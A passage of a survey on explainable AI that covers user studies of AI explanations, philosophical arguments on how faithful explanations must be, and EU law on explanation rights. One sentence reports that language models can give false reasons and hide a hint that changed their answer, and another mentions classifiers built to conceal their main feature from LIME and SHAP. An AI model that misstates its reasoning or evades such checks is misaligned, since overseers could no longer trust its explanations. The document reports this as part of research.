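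| What people saw | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened every excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty repeated | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The gap between right and wrong verdicts was 37 to 39 percentage points in every group, so the explanations did not help people tell them apart. Unlike in several of the earlier experiments, they did not significantly increase the use of wrong verdicts either. Their clearest effect was that people who saw them were less likely to open all the excerpts. The researchers had assigned the groups at random, so the explanations probably caused this. Reading less may have saved people effort with little downside, but Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation could quote evidence selectively, and readers might not notice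 if the documents were long.

When asked what they had based their decisions on, participants named the evidence in 68% of cases and the explanation in 52%. In their comments, they described comparing the two. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." The acceptance figures don't show a clear benefit from this, perhaps because explanations exposed some errors and made others more convincing. As in the experiments with faulty explanations, the comparison can reveal that an explanation misreads an article, but not whether the explanation describes how the model reached its verdict. The researchers had also edited some of the explanations by hand.

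The results agree with those of Kim and colleagues, whose participants relied less on wrong answers when they had sources. According to Warren and colleagues, participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. In this study, 64% of participants opened both excerpts for every claim, probably in part because the text appeared on the same page. The first testers read the evidence so closely that they largely ignored the AI. The researchers had asked them whether the claim was true, but then changed the question and added a five-minute time limit.

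Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence made people more critical of the AI's output. This is plausible, but every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how many wrong verdicts people would have used without it. A group with explanations but no excerpts would have provided that comparison.

### Faith in numbers

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted a robot because it displayed numbers, even though nobody had told them what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to. Participants with and without a background in AI trusted the numbers, but for different reasons.

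Ehsan and Riedl report that people with a background in AI found this robot the least understandable of the three but also more intelligent. They mistakenly hoped to use its Q-values later to correct it. Q-values show which action the robot rates highest but not why, so they would not reveal the cause of a failure.

Since participants only watched videos and had nothing to decide, the study can't show whether they would have relied on the robot.

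In the fact-checking study, participants used 62.6% of verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of those below it. Following the certainty figure did not help them, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that the model was right on half of them at either level. It would be sensible with a system that is right more often when it is more certain.

The figure is also easy to misread. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that reprints the study, shows that the researchers derived the model's uncertainty from entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its probability over "true", "false" and "not enough information". A certainty of 31% in "false" therefore doesn't mean that the claim has a 69% chance of being true.

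Numbers in the excerpts had a similar appeal. The researchers had withheld the sources' names to avoid bias, and some participants tried to judge reliability from the text's style or use of statistics. One wrote of trusting "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen showed whether a source was respectable.

The group whose "explanation" only repeated the verdict and certainty still rated it 4.7 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 5.0 and 5.1 for the two kinds of reasons. The diet app's users had been similarly satisfied with reasons that contained almost no information.

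### Readable reasons for calling a review fake

Some online shops assess whether customer reviews are genuine, usually without telling shoppers how they decided. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) argues that highlighting the words that most influenced the classifier would help shoppers little, however faithful the highlights were. Fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the highlighted words tend to reflect statistical patterns that mean nothing to a shopper.

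Researchers interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews. The interviewees looked for details of a real experience, a coherent story, believable emotion and clues to the reviewer's motives. The researchers wrote these cues into prompts for a language model, which then explained the classifier's verdicts in similar terms. Another 166 people compared these explanations with highlighted words. They rated the written explanations easier to understand, more satisfying, more persuasive and more helpful for making a decision, and reported more trust.

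None of these ratings depends on whether the explanation matches the classifier's actual reason for its verdict. Suppose a classifier flags an honest hotel review because it contains "definitely" and "amazing", but the language model's explanation is that the review lacks detail about the stay. The guest adds two sentences about the shower, and the classifier flags the review again because both words are still there. A faithful explanation would have highlighted the two words, but she might have dismissed it as a glitch.

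Naveed and colleagues accept that the explanations are only loosely tied to the model because they judge explanations by whether users can reason with them. They also recognise that free text can be too persuasive. Their ratings don't show whether it was, because people can find an explanation helpful and still misjudge reviews. The controlled experiments give reason for caution, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them spot the wrong ones. The ten interviews are better evidence of what shoppers look for in a review, though ten people are too few to show how common each cue is.

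### Arguments with a missing premise

An explanation can mislead even if it is entirely true of the model. In *What do you base that conclusion on?*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Gothenburg, Berman (2026) imagines a bank that adds up the digits of an applicant's income and grants the loan if the sum is even. Someone who earns €31,000 gets the loan because 3 + 1 = 4. The bank tells all applicants that it based its decision on their income. Applicants with high incomes who get a loan will naturally but wrongly assume that they got it because they earn enough.

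In 2020 the Swedish public employment service introduced a neural network that predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months and recommends what support to offer. Its explanations left a similar gap, because they listed ten factors behind each assessment, such as the jobseeker's city and length of unemployment, but not how those factors had contributed. A caseworker told interviewers that "sometimes one cannot really understand what tilts the scale". The remarks Berman quotes show that staff noticed the gap, but not what they assumed to fill it.

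Berman studied medical conversations that involved no AI and found that people usually support a judgement with an argument that leaves a premise unstated, known as an enthymeme. The listener supplies the rest, much as with an implicature. He designed software that explains predictions about spinal surgery in the same way:

- **Verdict:** This patient has a higher chance than average of being satisfied with surgery.
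- **Stated premise:** The patient has relatively mild back pain.
- **Missing premise:** The model associates milder back pain with a higher chance of satisfaction.

To ensure that the missing premise is true of the model, Berman uses generalised linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. The prediction can be written as a comparison with a reference patient, such as the average one:

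prediction = *g*⁻¹(β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢ*r*ᵢ + Σᵢ βᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ))

Here *x*ᵢ is the patient's value for feature *i*, *r*ᵢ is the reference patient's value, βᵢ is the weight and β₀ is a constant. The function *g*⁻¹ converts the total into a probability that rises with the total. Feature *i* contributes βᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patient's pain is 4 out of 10, the average is 6 and the weight is −0.2. Pain then contributes −0.2 × (4 − 6), or +0.4. In a logistic model, which adds up log odds, that would raise an average chance of 61% to 70%.

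A listener who hears "relatively mild back pain" given as a reason for optimism can then infer the missing premise safely:

1. The software uses "relatively mild" only if the patient's pain is below the reference, so *x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ is negative.
2. It gives the pain as a reason for optimism only if βᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) is positive.
3. The weight βᵢ must therefore be negative.
4. Features in these models don't interact, so a negative weight means that less pain raises the prediction for every patient.

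The explanation's wording depends on the reference the patient is compared with. Compared with an ideal candidate for surgery whose pain is 1, the same patient has "relatively severe back pain", which counts against success. Changing the reference doesn't change the prediction or supply the missing premise.

Step 4 fails for a neural network. SHAP might correctly show that mild pain raised the prediction for one patient, but mild pain might lower it for a patient with a different combination of features. Berman cites a 2021 experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which some people who saw SHAP explanations assumed that each feature worked in one direction, and called the model illogical when a feature didn't. This supports his view of what listeners assume when they hear an explanation.

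The guarantee covers only claims about the model. If the severity and duration of pain are closely related, the model may give one of them a misleading weight. "The model associates long-lasting pain with satisfaction" could then be true while "patients with long-lasting pain are more likely to be satisfied" is false. Berman therefore recommends that the software mention the model when it states the missing premise. But if the software leaves that premise out, the listener may still fill in the claim about patients.

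The guarantee also doesn't cover the dermatologist's inference that nothing else mattered. Berman's prototype shows at most three positive and three negative factors unless the user clicks "Show more". When a feature's values have no order, the listener can't complete the argument. "Treated at university hospital" might appear as a negative factor, but the listener can't tell from that whether a public or a private clinic would have been better.

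### Four surgeons and a prediction

Berman tried the prototype with four orthopaedic surgeons who had used an existing tool for predicting the results of spinal surgery. Three attended a workshop, and one tested the prototype alone and sent comments by email. One of the four was a research collaborator but was not involved in building the prototype or organising the workshop.

Each surgeon at the workshop saw a randomly generated patient case and wrote a short answer for a patient asking why the computer gives that probability. One surgeon, who volunteered to share his answer, wrote that the patient's 76% chance of being satisfied was 10% worse than average because of long-lasting back pain and other diseases. He added that age lowered the chance "somewhat" and that being a pensioner also looked like a negative factor.

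This single answer was consistent with the tool, but much of it repeats what was on the screen. A stricter test would be to ask surgeons what the tool would predict if the same patient had milder pain. To answer, they would have to supply the missing premise.

Two surgeons were unsure how to tell patients where the predictions came from. One asked whether he could say that the model used a group of patients who had given similar answers to the questionnaire. The model actually learns from all the patients in its data with the same diagnosis. The premises about pain and age were true of the model, but they had not given him an accurate understanding of how it worked. Berman added a note to the tool to correct this.

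Another participant, a surgeon, asked whether satisfaction really changes with age in a straight line or follows a curve. Berman checked the data and found a slight curve, peaking at about 35. The question shows that the surgeon had understood the model's rule and compared it with his own knowledge. People in the controlled experiments also noticed implausible explanations, but often because the explanation itself was wrong. Berman's explanations are faithful, so the surgeon had noticed a real simplification in the model. Spotting such faults is useful because the models are only moderately accurate. Given one patient who was satisfied with surgery and one who was not, they rank the satisfied patient higher 65% to 69% of the time.

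None of these studies measures how people interpret explanations from a system in everyday use. When Berman wrote, the version of the surgical tool that Swedish clinics were using did not explain individual predictions. He reports that a follow-up study is examining how people use the new explanations when they make decisions together.

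## How faithful an explanation must be

Berman's model was simple, so he could make sure that listeners filled in a true premise. Most AI systems are far more complex, and tests suggest that explanations of their verdicts only partly match the model. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much mismatch is acceptable.

### Replacing the opaque model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for the strictest standard in 2019. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, quotes her claim that "Explanations must be wrong." Her argument is roughly this:

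1. An explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model that imitates it.
2. If the second model matched the first in every case, developers could use the second and discard the first.
3. They keep the first because the match is imperfect, so the explanation is wrong somewhere.
4. The people who receive explanations can't tell which ones are wrong.
5. For high-stakes decisions, developers should therefore use models that people can follow directly.

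*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives a geometric reason for the third step. LIME approximates a model with a linear one, and a straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere. Suppose that a risk score is the square of a mole's width in millimetres. The line tangent to the curve at 2 mm predicts a score of 20 for a mole 6 mm wide, but the true score is 36. An explanation that is accurate for one patient can therefore be badly wrong for another.

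The mismatch can be large in practice. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) cites a 2019 comparison in which the best imitation agreed with the original model nearly 85% of the time, and LIME often scored lower. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that imitations also tend to be less accurate on borderline cases, where people would most want an explanation.

An explanation that is wrong about some cases can still be right about the case at hand. Some explanations, such as counterfactuals, come from the original model rather than an imitation of it. "Without the ruler, the verdict would have been benign" can therefore be exactly true, even though it leaves a lot out. Rudin's supporters can still rely on the fourth step, because the dermatologist can't tell a good explanation from a bad one by looking at it.

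The harder objection is that a simple model may not do the task well enough. Babic and colleagues favour simple models where they work, but point out that such models are hard to build for images and text, and that sometimes an equally accurate one may not exist. A defender of Rudin can reply that complicated data often have a simpler underlying structure. Babic and colleagues accept this, but add that the structure can be difficult to find.

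Simple models can also be hard to follow. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* distinguishes models that a person can inspect piece by piece from those a person can take in all at once. A linear model with hundreds of features can only be inspected piece by piece, so someone still has to choose which features to show, and users may assume that the rest didn't matter.

### Useful falsehoods

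Páez argues that simplified models of a neural network can be useful, though he accepts that they are always false. Philosophers of science commonly hold that an explanation has to be true. Páez argues that nobody can give a true account of how a deep network gets from the features of an input to a verdict, so explanation is the wrong goal. He proposes understanding instead, which people show by using the system successfully. For that goal, a simplified model only has to be true enough.

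Páez argues against Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who claimed in 2021 that an explanation remains an explanation however complicated it gets. On their view, a list of a network's weights and the numbers fed into it explains why it put an image in a certain class. Páez replies, convincingly, that nobody can relate those weights to the features of the image. He also argues, less convincingly, that nobody can verify which weights produced the verdict, because many different settings would be about equally accurate. But developers can read the weights of the network they are running, even if they don't know what the weights mean.

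Successful use is an unreliable test of understanding. A dermatologist may wrongly believe that a classifier responds to a lesion's borders when it relies on rulers in the photos. She may still predict its verdicts well until she moves to a clinic without rulers. Páez could reply that success should include new settings like this one. But to predict the verdicts there, the dermatologist would need to know about the rulers, so her understanding would have to be true on that point.

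Another defence compares explanation methods with idealizations, which are deliberate distortions that help people understand something. Sullivan reports that the philosopher Will Fleisher defends feature attributions in this way. A standard example of an idealization is the ideal gas law:

*PV* = *nRT*

Here *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* its temperature and *R* a constant. The law treats gas particles as if they never interacted, which is false. According to Fleisher, feature attributions have the same virtues as such laws. They are simple, they separate what made a difference from what didn't, and they focus on one causal pattern. LIME might grey out everything in the photograph except the mole's border, as if the rest had no effect.

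The ideal gas law departs from how real gases work and sometimes gives wrong answers, yet students learn something from it. So those two faults can't be enough to rule out understanding, as critics of LIME assume when they say it can't provide understanding because it works differently from the original model and sometimes disagrees with it.

The comparison is less favourable when it comes to checking. Physicists can write a more exact equation and see how much the simple law leaves out:

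*PV* ÷ *nRT* = 1 + *B*(*n* ÷ *V*) + *C*(*n* ÷ *V*)² + …

*B* and *C* depend on the gas and its temperature. In a thin gas, *n* ÷ *V* is small and the corrections are close to zero. A first correction of 0.1% at one density becomes 10% at a hundred times that density, and a physicist knows to stop using the simple law. The dermatologist has no such equation for what the overlay leaves out. Sullivan adds that the gas law works well largely because the people who use it know where it is false.

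A defender could reply that some good idealizations leave out things that matter. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists have used models that assume an infinite population reproducing asexually. These assumptions are badly wrong about bats, but they make the benefit of returning favours easier to see. An overlay could likewise omit the ruler to isolate the effect of the border. This might suit an engineer studying how the classifier handles borders, but the dermatologist needs to know about the ruler because she has to decide what to do about a patient.

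### Reasons in everyday terms

Zerilli defends short explanations in the language that people use for each other's decisions. His argument has three premises:

1. People judge officials' decisions by short statements of what the officials believed and wanted. When a council bans tall buildings, residents ask for its reasons and not for scans of the councillors' brains.
2. Neural networks are as hard to inspect as brains, and they increasingly do officials' work. The same standard should apply to them unless there is a special reason against it.
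3. If an explanation is short and allows accurate predictions, someone who knows the field can usually use it to judge whether a decision was justified.

Zerilli borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent because this makes it easier to predict. A chess player, for example, can predict a computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Since Zerilli does not claim that software has beliefs as people do, Graff's objection that classifiers have no reasons of their own does little to weaken Zerilli's argument.

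One example is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. The explanation "It takes snow as a sign of a wolf" is short, lets users predict the classifier's mistakes and shows them that its reason is bad. They can reject the verdict without knowing what happened inside the network.

Zerilli acknowledges that a short reason isn't always enough. Another system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. This was probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor who knew only that the system counted asthma in the patient's favour wouldn't know how to interpret its recommendation.

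The main weakness is in the third premise, because an explanation can predict verdicts well but cite the wrong cause. Zerilli discusses a model that predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, both correlated with race in its data. He says an explanation that cited race would be misleading to some extent, but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, because it would reflect a real correlation. Such an explanation may be valuable to someone studying the system's effects on different groups, but a prisoner who wants to challenge his score needs to know that it came from his criminal record, which might contain a mistake.

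Zerilli limits his argument to models that learn from labelled examples, and he also assumes that these are too simple to have deceptive motives. That assumption would be unsafe for language models, which can give a false reason on request and often fail to mention a hint that changed their answer.

### Asking which distortions are acceptable

Sullivan agrees that explanations may contain falsehoods, but wants developers to justify each kind. Her example of a bad distortion is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, but that nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the 5 km limit was later removed. The London Underground map also distorts distances and directions, but passengers can still use it to plan a journey.

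Her framework is called SIDEs, short for "Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'". The table applies its four steps to the red border.

| Step | What developers must settle | For the red border |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the explanation is for | Helping a dermatologist decide whether to rely on "malignant" |
| Idealization practice | What kind of distortion suits that purpose, and why | Highlight what made a difference, and distort only what didn't |
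| Ideals and rules | What counts as making a difference, and how to test it | Removing the uncoloured parts must not change the verdict |
| User-facing explanation | Whether users understand the purpose and limits | She must know that the overlay is a simplification |

The second row describes minimalist idealization, and the gas law is an example of it. Sullivan assumes for the sake of argument that explanation methods are also meant to idealize in this way, and considers three possible rules for testing whether they succeed. In her notation, *b* is the original model and *e* is the model that explains it.

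- **Map:** *b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for every input *x*. The two models always give the same output.
- **Elimination:** *b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*) for every set *Y* of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. *X* is the full set of features, so removing the supposedly irrelevant ones leaves the verdict unchanged.
- **Prob:** P(rule holds for *x*) > *t*. One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold *t*.

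The map rule doesn't account for a model's reasons, since two models could agree on every photograph even if one used the border and the other used the ruler. Elimination is closer to what the dermatologist needs. In an invented example, the classifier adds 0.4 for the border and 0.3 for the ruler, and outputs "malignant" when the total is above 0.5. Removing the ruler lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.4 and changes the verdict to "benign". The overlay presented the ruler as irrelevant, so it fails the elimination test.

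On another photograph, the border might add 0.6. Removing the ruler then lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6, but the verdict stays the same, so the overlay passes even though a third of the score came from the ruler. An overlay can therefore pass elimination and still lead the dermatologist to overestimate how strongly the border alone supports the verdict.

The rule also takes a lot of work to test. Removing only a ruler or only a strip of hair might not change the verdict, even if removing both would, so developers would have to test combinations of regions. With 20 uncoloured regions, there are more than a million combinations.

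Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fail as minimalist idealizations. Agreement of 85% or less fails the map rule, and she thinks even a threshold of 80% may be too low for the probabilistic version. She knew of no experiment that tested the elimination rule directly, but her indirect evidence includes a 2020 study in which researchers built classifiers whose most important feature LIME and SHAP failed to reveal. The study shows that the methods can fail, but not how often they fail on ordinary classifiers.

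Developers could respond by adopting a different practice, such as combining LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals. Chemists sometimes use several incompatible models of the same molecule because each is good for something different. In the 2020 study, attacks designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. Sullivan considers combining methods promising for engineers who audit models, but warns that several conflicting explanations could overwhelm other users. She also insists that developers must justify a new practice and can't just declare that their method follows one.

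### What users take an explanation to mean

An overlay could pass every test of faithfulness to the model and still mislead the dermatologist. Jacovi and Goldberg address this by distinguishing causal attribution, the account of what led to the verdict, from social attribution, the intention or behaviour that people read into that account. They call an explanation "aligned" when the model behaves as users assume.

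In a hypothetical example, a review describes an interesting film about the history of Iran but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The selector in a two-part classifier has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it chooses a negative verdict and passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlight is faithful by the accepted definition, but a reader would not guess from it that changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have made the verdict positive.

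Jacovi and Goldberg list several things that users might reasonably assume about a highlight. Three of them apply to the red border:

- The border supports the verdict. This is true on both of the photographs in the example above.
- The border would have been enough for the verdict. This is false on the first photograph, where it adds 0.4, and true on the second, where it adds 0.6.
- The border includes everything that influenced the verdict. This is false on both.

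"The border mattered" needs only the first assumption to be true. The dermatologist infers the third.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose having the model reach its verdict from the full input, then select a highlight, and finally check that the model gives the same verdict from the highlight alone. This check would reject the overlay on the first photograph and accept it on the second. The procedure guarantees that the first two assumptions hold, but not the third, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that such highlights include all the evidence.

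Users may make the third assumption anyway. Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that developers control how a model works but not how people interpret it, and recommend starting from what users are likely to assume. They based their list of assumptions on argument rather than on asking users, so developers would need to find out which assumptions their own users make.

Developers could then correct the dermatologist's assumption, perhaps with a caption such as "the ruler also contributed to this verdict". Or they could make it true by cropping every photograph to the lesion before it reaches the classifier. She would then be right to ignore the ruler, because it couldn't affect the verdict.

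Making explanations more convincing would not help. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users want to know how the model reached its verdict, not to be persuaded that the verdict is right. If the verdict is wrong, they consider an explanation designed to persuade closer to a lie than to an innocent mistake.

### Justifying or certifying the verdict

Babic and colleagues think that the people affected by a verdict need a justification for it rather than an explanation. They argue that post hoc methods don't reveal the reasons that produced a verdict, though they are meant to, whereas people can give reasons in its favour without knowing how the model works. In their view, a reliable system whose verdicts people can justify deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

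They compare this with an appeals court. The appeal judge examines the reasons in the trial judge's written decision and doesn't try to find out what the trial judge was actually thinking. Similarly, a patient who is low on the waiting list for a kidney could learn how the list weighs need, the chance of success and expected years of life, and then argue about whether those are the right considerations.

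One objection is that someone can write a good justification for a decision made for a bad reason. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal judge. For AI systems, they respond in part by looking at outcomes as well as individual decisions. They imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and refuses treatment to Black patients four times as often as to white patients. The difference might be justified if the white patients were sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital's measure missed illness in Black patients.

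Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the measure works, so justification can't fully replace explanation. Another of their examples supports this conclusion. To show that understanding a system doesn't always produce trust, they describe a simple, transparent system for allocating organs that puts people who drive red sports cars at a disadvantage. But understanding that system is still useful, because it reveals a reason to distrust it.

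Babic and colleagues build on Robbins, who argued in 2019 that the demand for an explanation should apply to the decision, not to whoever or whatever made it. For the mole, a doctor would have to show why a biopsy is appropriate, but wouldn't have to explain the classifier's internal workings. But Robbins also argued that if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they don't need machine learning to make the decision. Babic and colleagues reply that people may know which considerations should count but not how much weight to give each. A law school might agree to consider only grades and test scores, and still use a model to find the best way of combining them.

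Afroogh and colleagues want experts to certify AI systems instead of explaining them to users. They argue that accurate explanations are too complicated for most users and that simple ones are inaccurate. They propose that experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. Users could then rely on the results, much as patients take paracetamol although scientists don't fully understand how it works. Developers would continue to study the models' internal workings for their own purposes.

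Afroogh and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on explanations with a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased system that explained its verdicts, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias.

The dilemma does not apply to every explanation. "Removing the ruler lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.4" is simple and can be accurate, although it leaves most of the rest of the model unexplained. Part of the dilemma comes from how Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI. By their definition, the second model is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful, and a completely faithful one would belong to interpretable AI.

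Like any test result, a certificate may not hold in a clinic with different photographs, although a new test there would solve that problem. A rejected loan applicant also can't learn from a certificate whether the lender used someone else's payment history by mistake.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, and that wording bears on how faithful an explanation must be. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

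The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. It could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, but neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If a company says that the information includes trade secrets, the company must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

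The word "actually" seems to rule out a justification unrelated to how the company reached its result. The requirement to be intelligible rules out the complete list of weights that Erasmus and colleagues would count as an explanation. The Court's example is close to a counterfactual explanation, which can be accurate without describing the whole model. The Court did not say how to measure accuracy.

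Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations", from the organisation using an AI system, of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring, when a decision significantly affects someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Medical devices are generally high-risk under a different annex, so the dermatologist's patient would probably have no claim under Article 86.

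The Act set 2 August 2026 as its general date of application. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it isn't clear that the right it grants was postponed too.

### Different standards for different purposes

Some of the disagreement about faithfulness disappears once it is clear what the explanation is for. The table compares four purposes.

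| Purpose | What must be accurate | What the explanation can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting a verdict | Which facts about the person affected it, and in which direction | How the model combined them |
| Acting on a verdict | Any influence that would change what the user should do | Influences that would not |
| Verifying a verdict | The evidence that the verdict is right | How the model reached it |
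| Auditing a system | The pattern over many verdicts | The full story of any one verdict |

To contest a verdict, a person needs to know its real cause. If a bank cites missed payments but its model relied on the applicant's postcode, she could correct her payment history and still be refused. Zerilli's standard of accurate prediction isn't strict enough for her, because missed payments might be more common in her postcode and so predict the bank's refusals fairly well.

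Acting on a verdict can also require facts about the world. Suppose a counterfactual explanation correctly states that the bank would have approved the applicant if her income had been higher. She moves to a better-paid job, but the bank refuses her again because the model also uses time in the current job. The explanation was true of the model but bad advice. Sullivan therefore wants developers to separate advice about what to change from explanations of why the applicant was refused. The biggest influence on the refusal might be something she can't change, such as her race. If the advice left that out and she took it as the reason for the refusal, it would hide the discrimination.

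An explanation used for verification doesn't have to describe the model at all if it proves the verdict, as the route through Fok and Weld's maze does. Few medical or lending verdicts come with such a proof, so their users usually have to use one of the other standards.

Auditors can work with less reliable explanations because they see many of them. Suppose a classifier relied on rulers for 50 verdicts, and each saliency map has an independent one in ten chance of revealing this. A dermatologist who sees one map has a 90% chance of missing the rulers' influence, while an auditor who sees all 50 has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰). Sullivan similarly thinks that a probabilistic rule could suit people looking for faults and bias in a model, but not users who want the actual reason for one decision.

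This calculation assumes that the maps' failures are unrelated. If the developers had blanked out the corner where the ruler lies, none of the 50 maps would show the ruler. The auditor would then have to remove the rulers from the photographs and run the classifier again.
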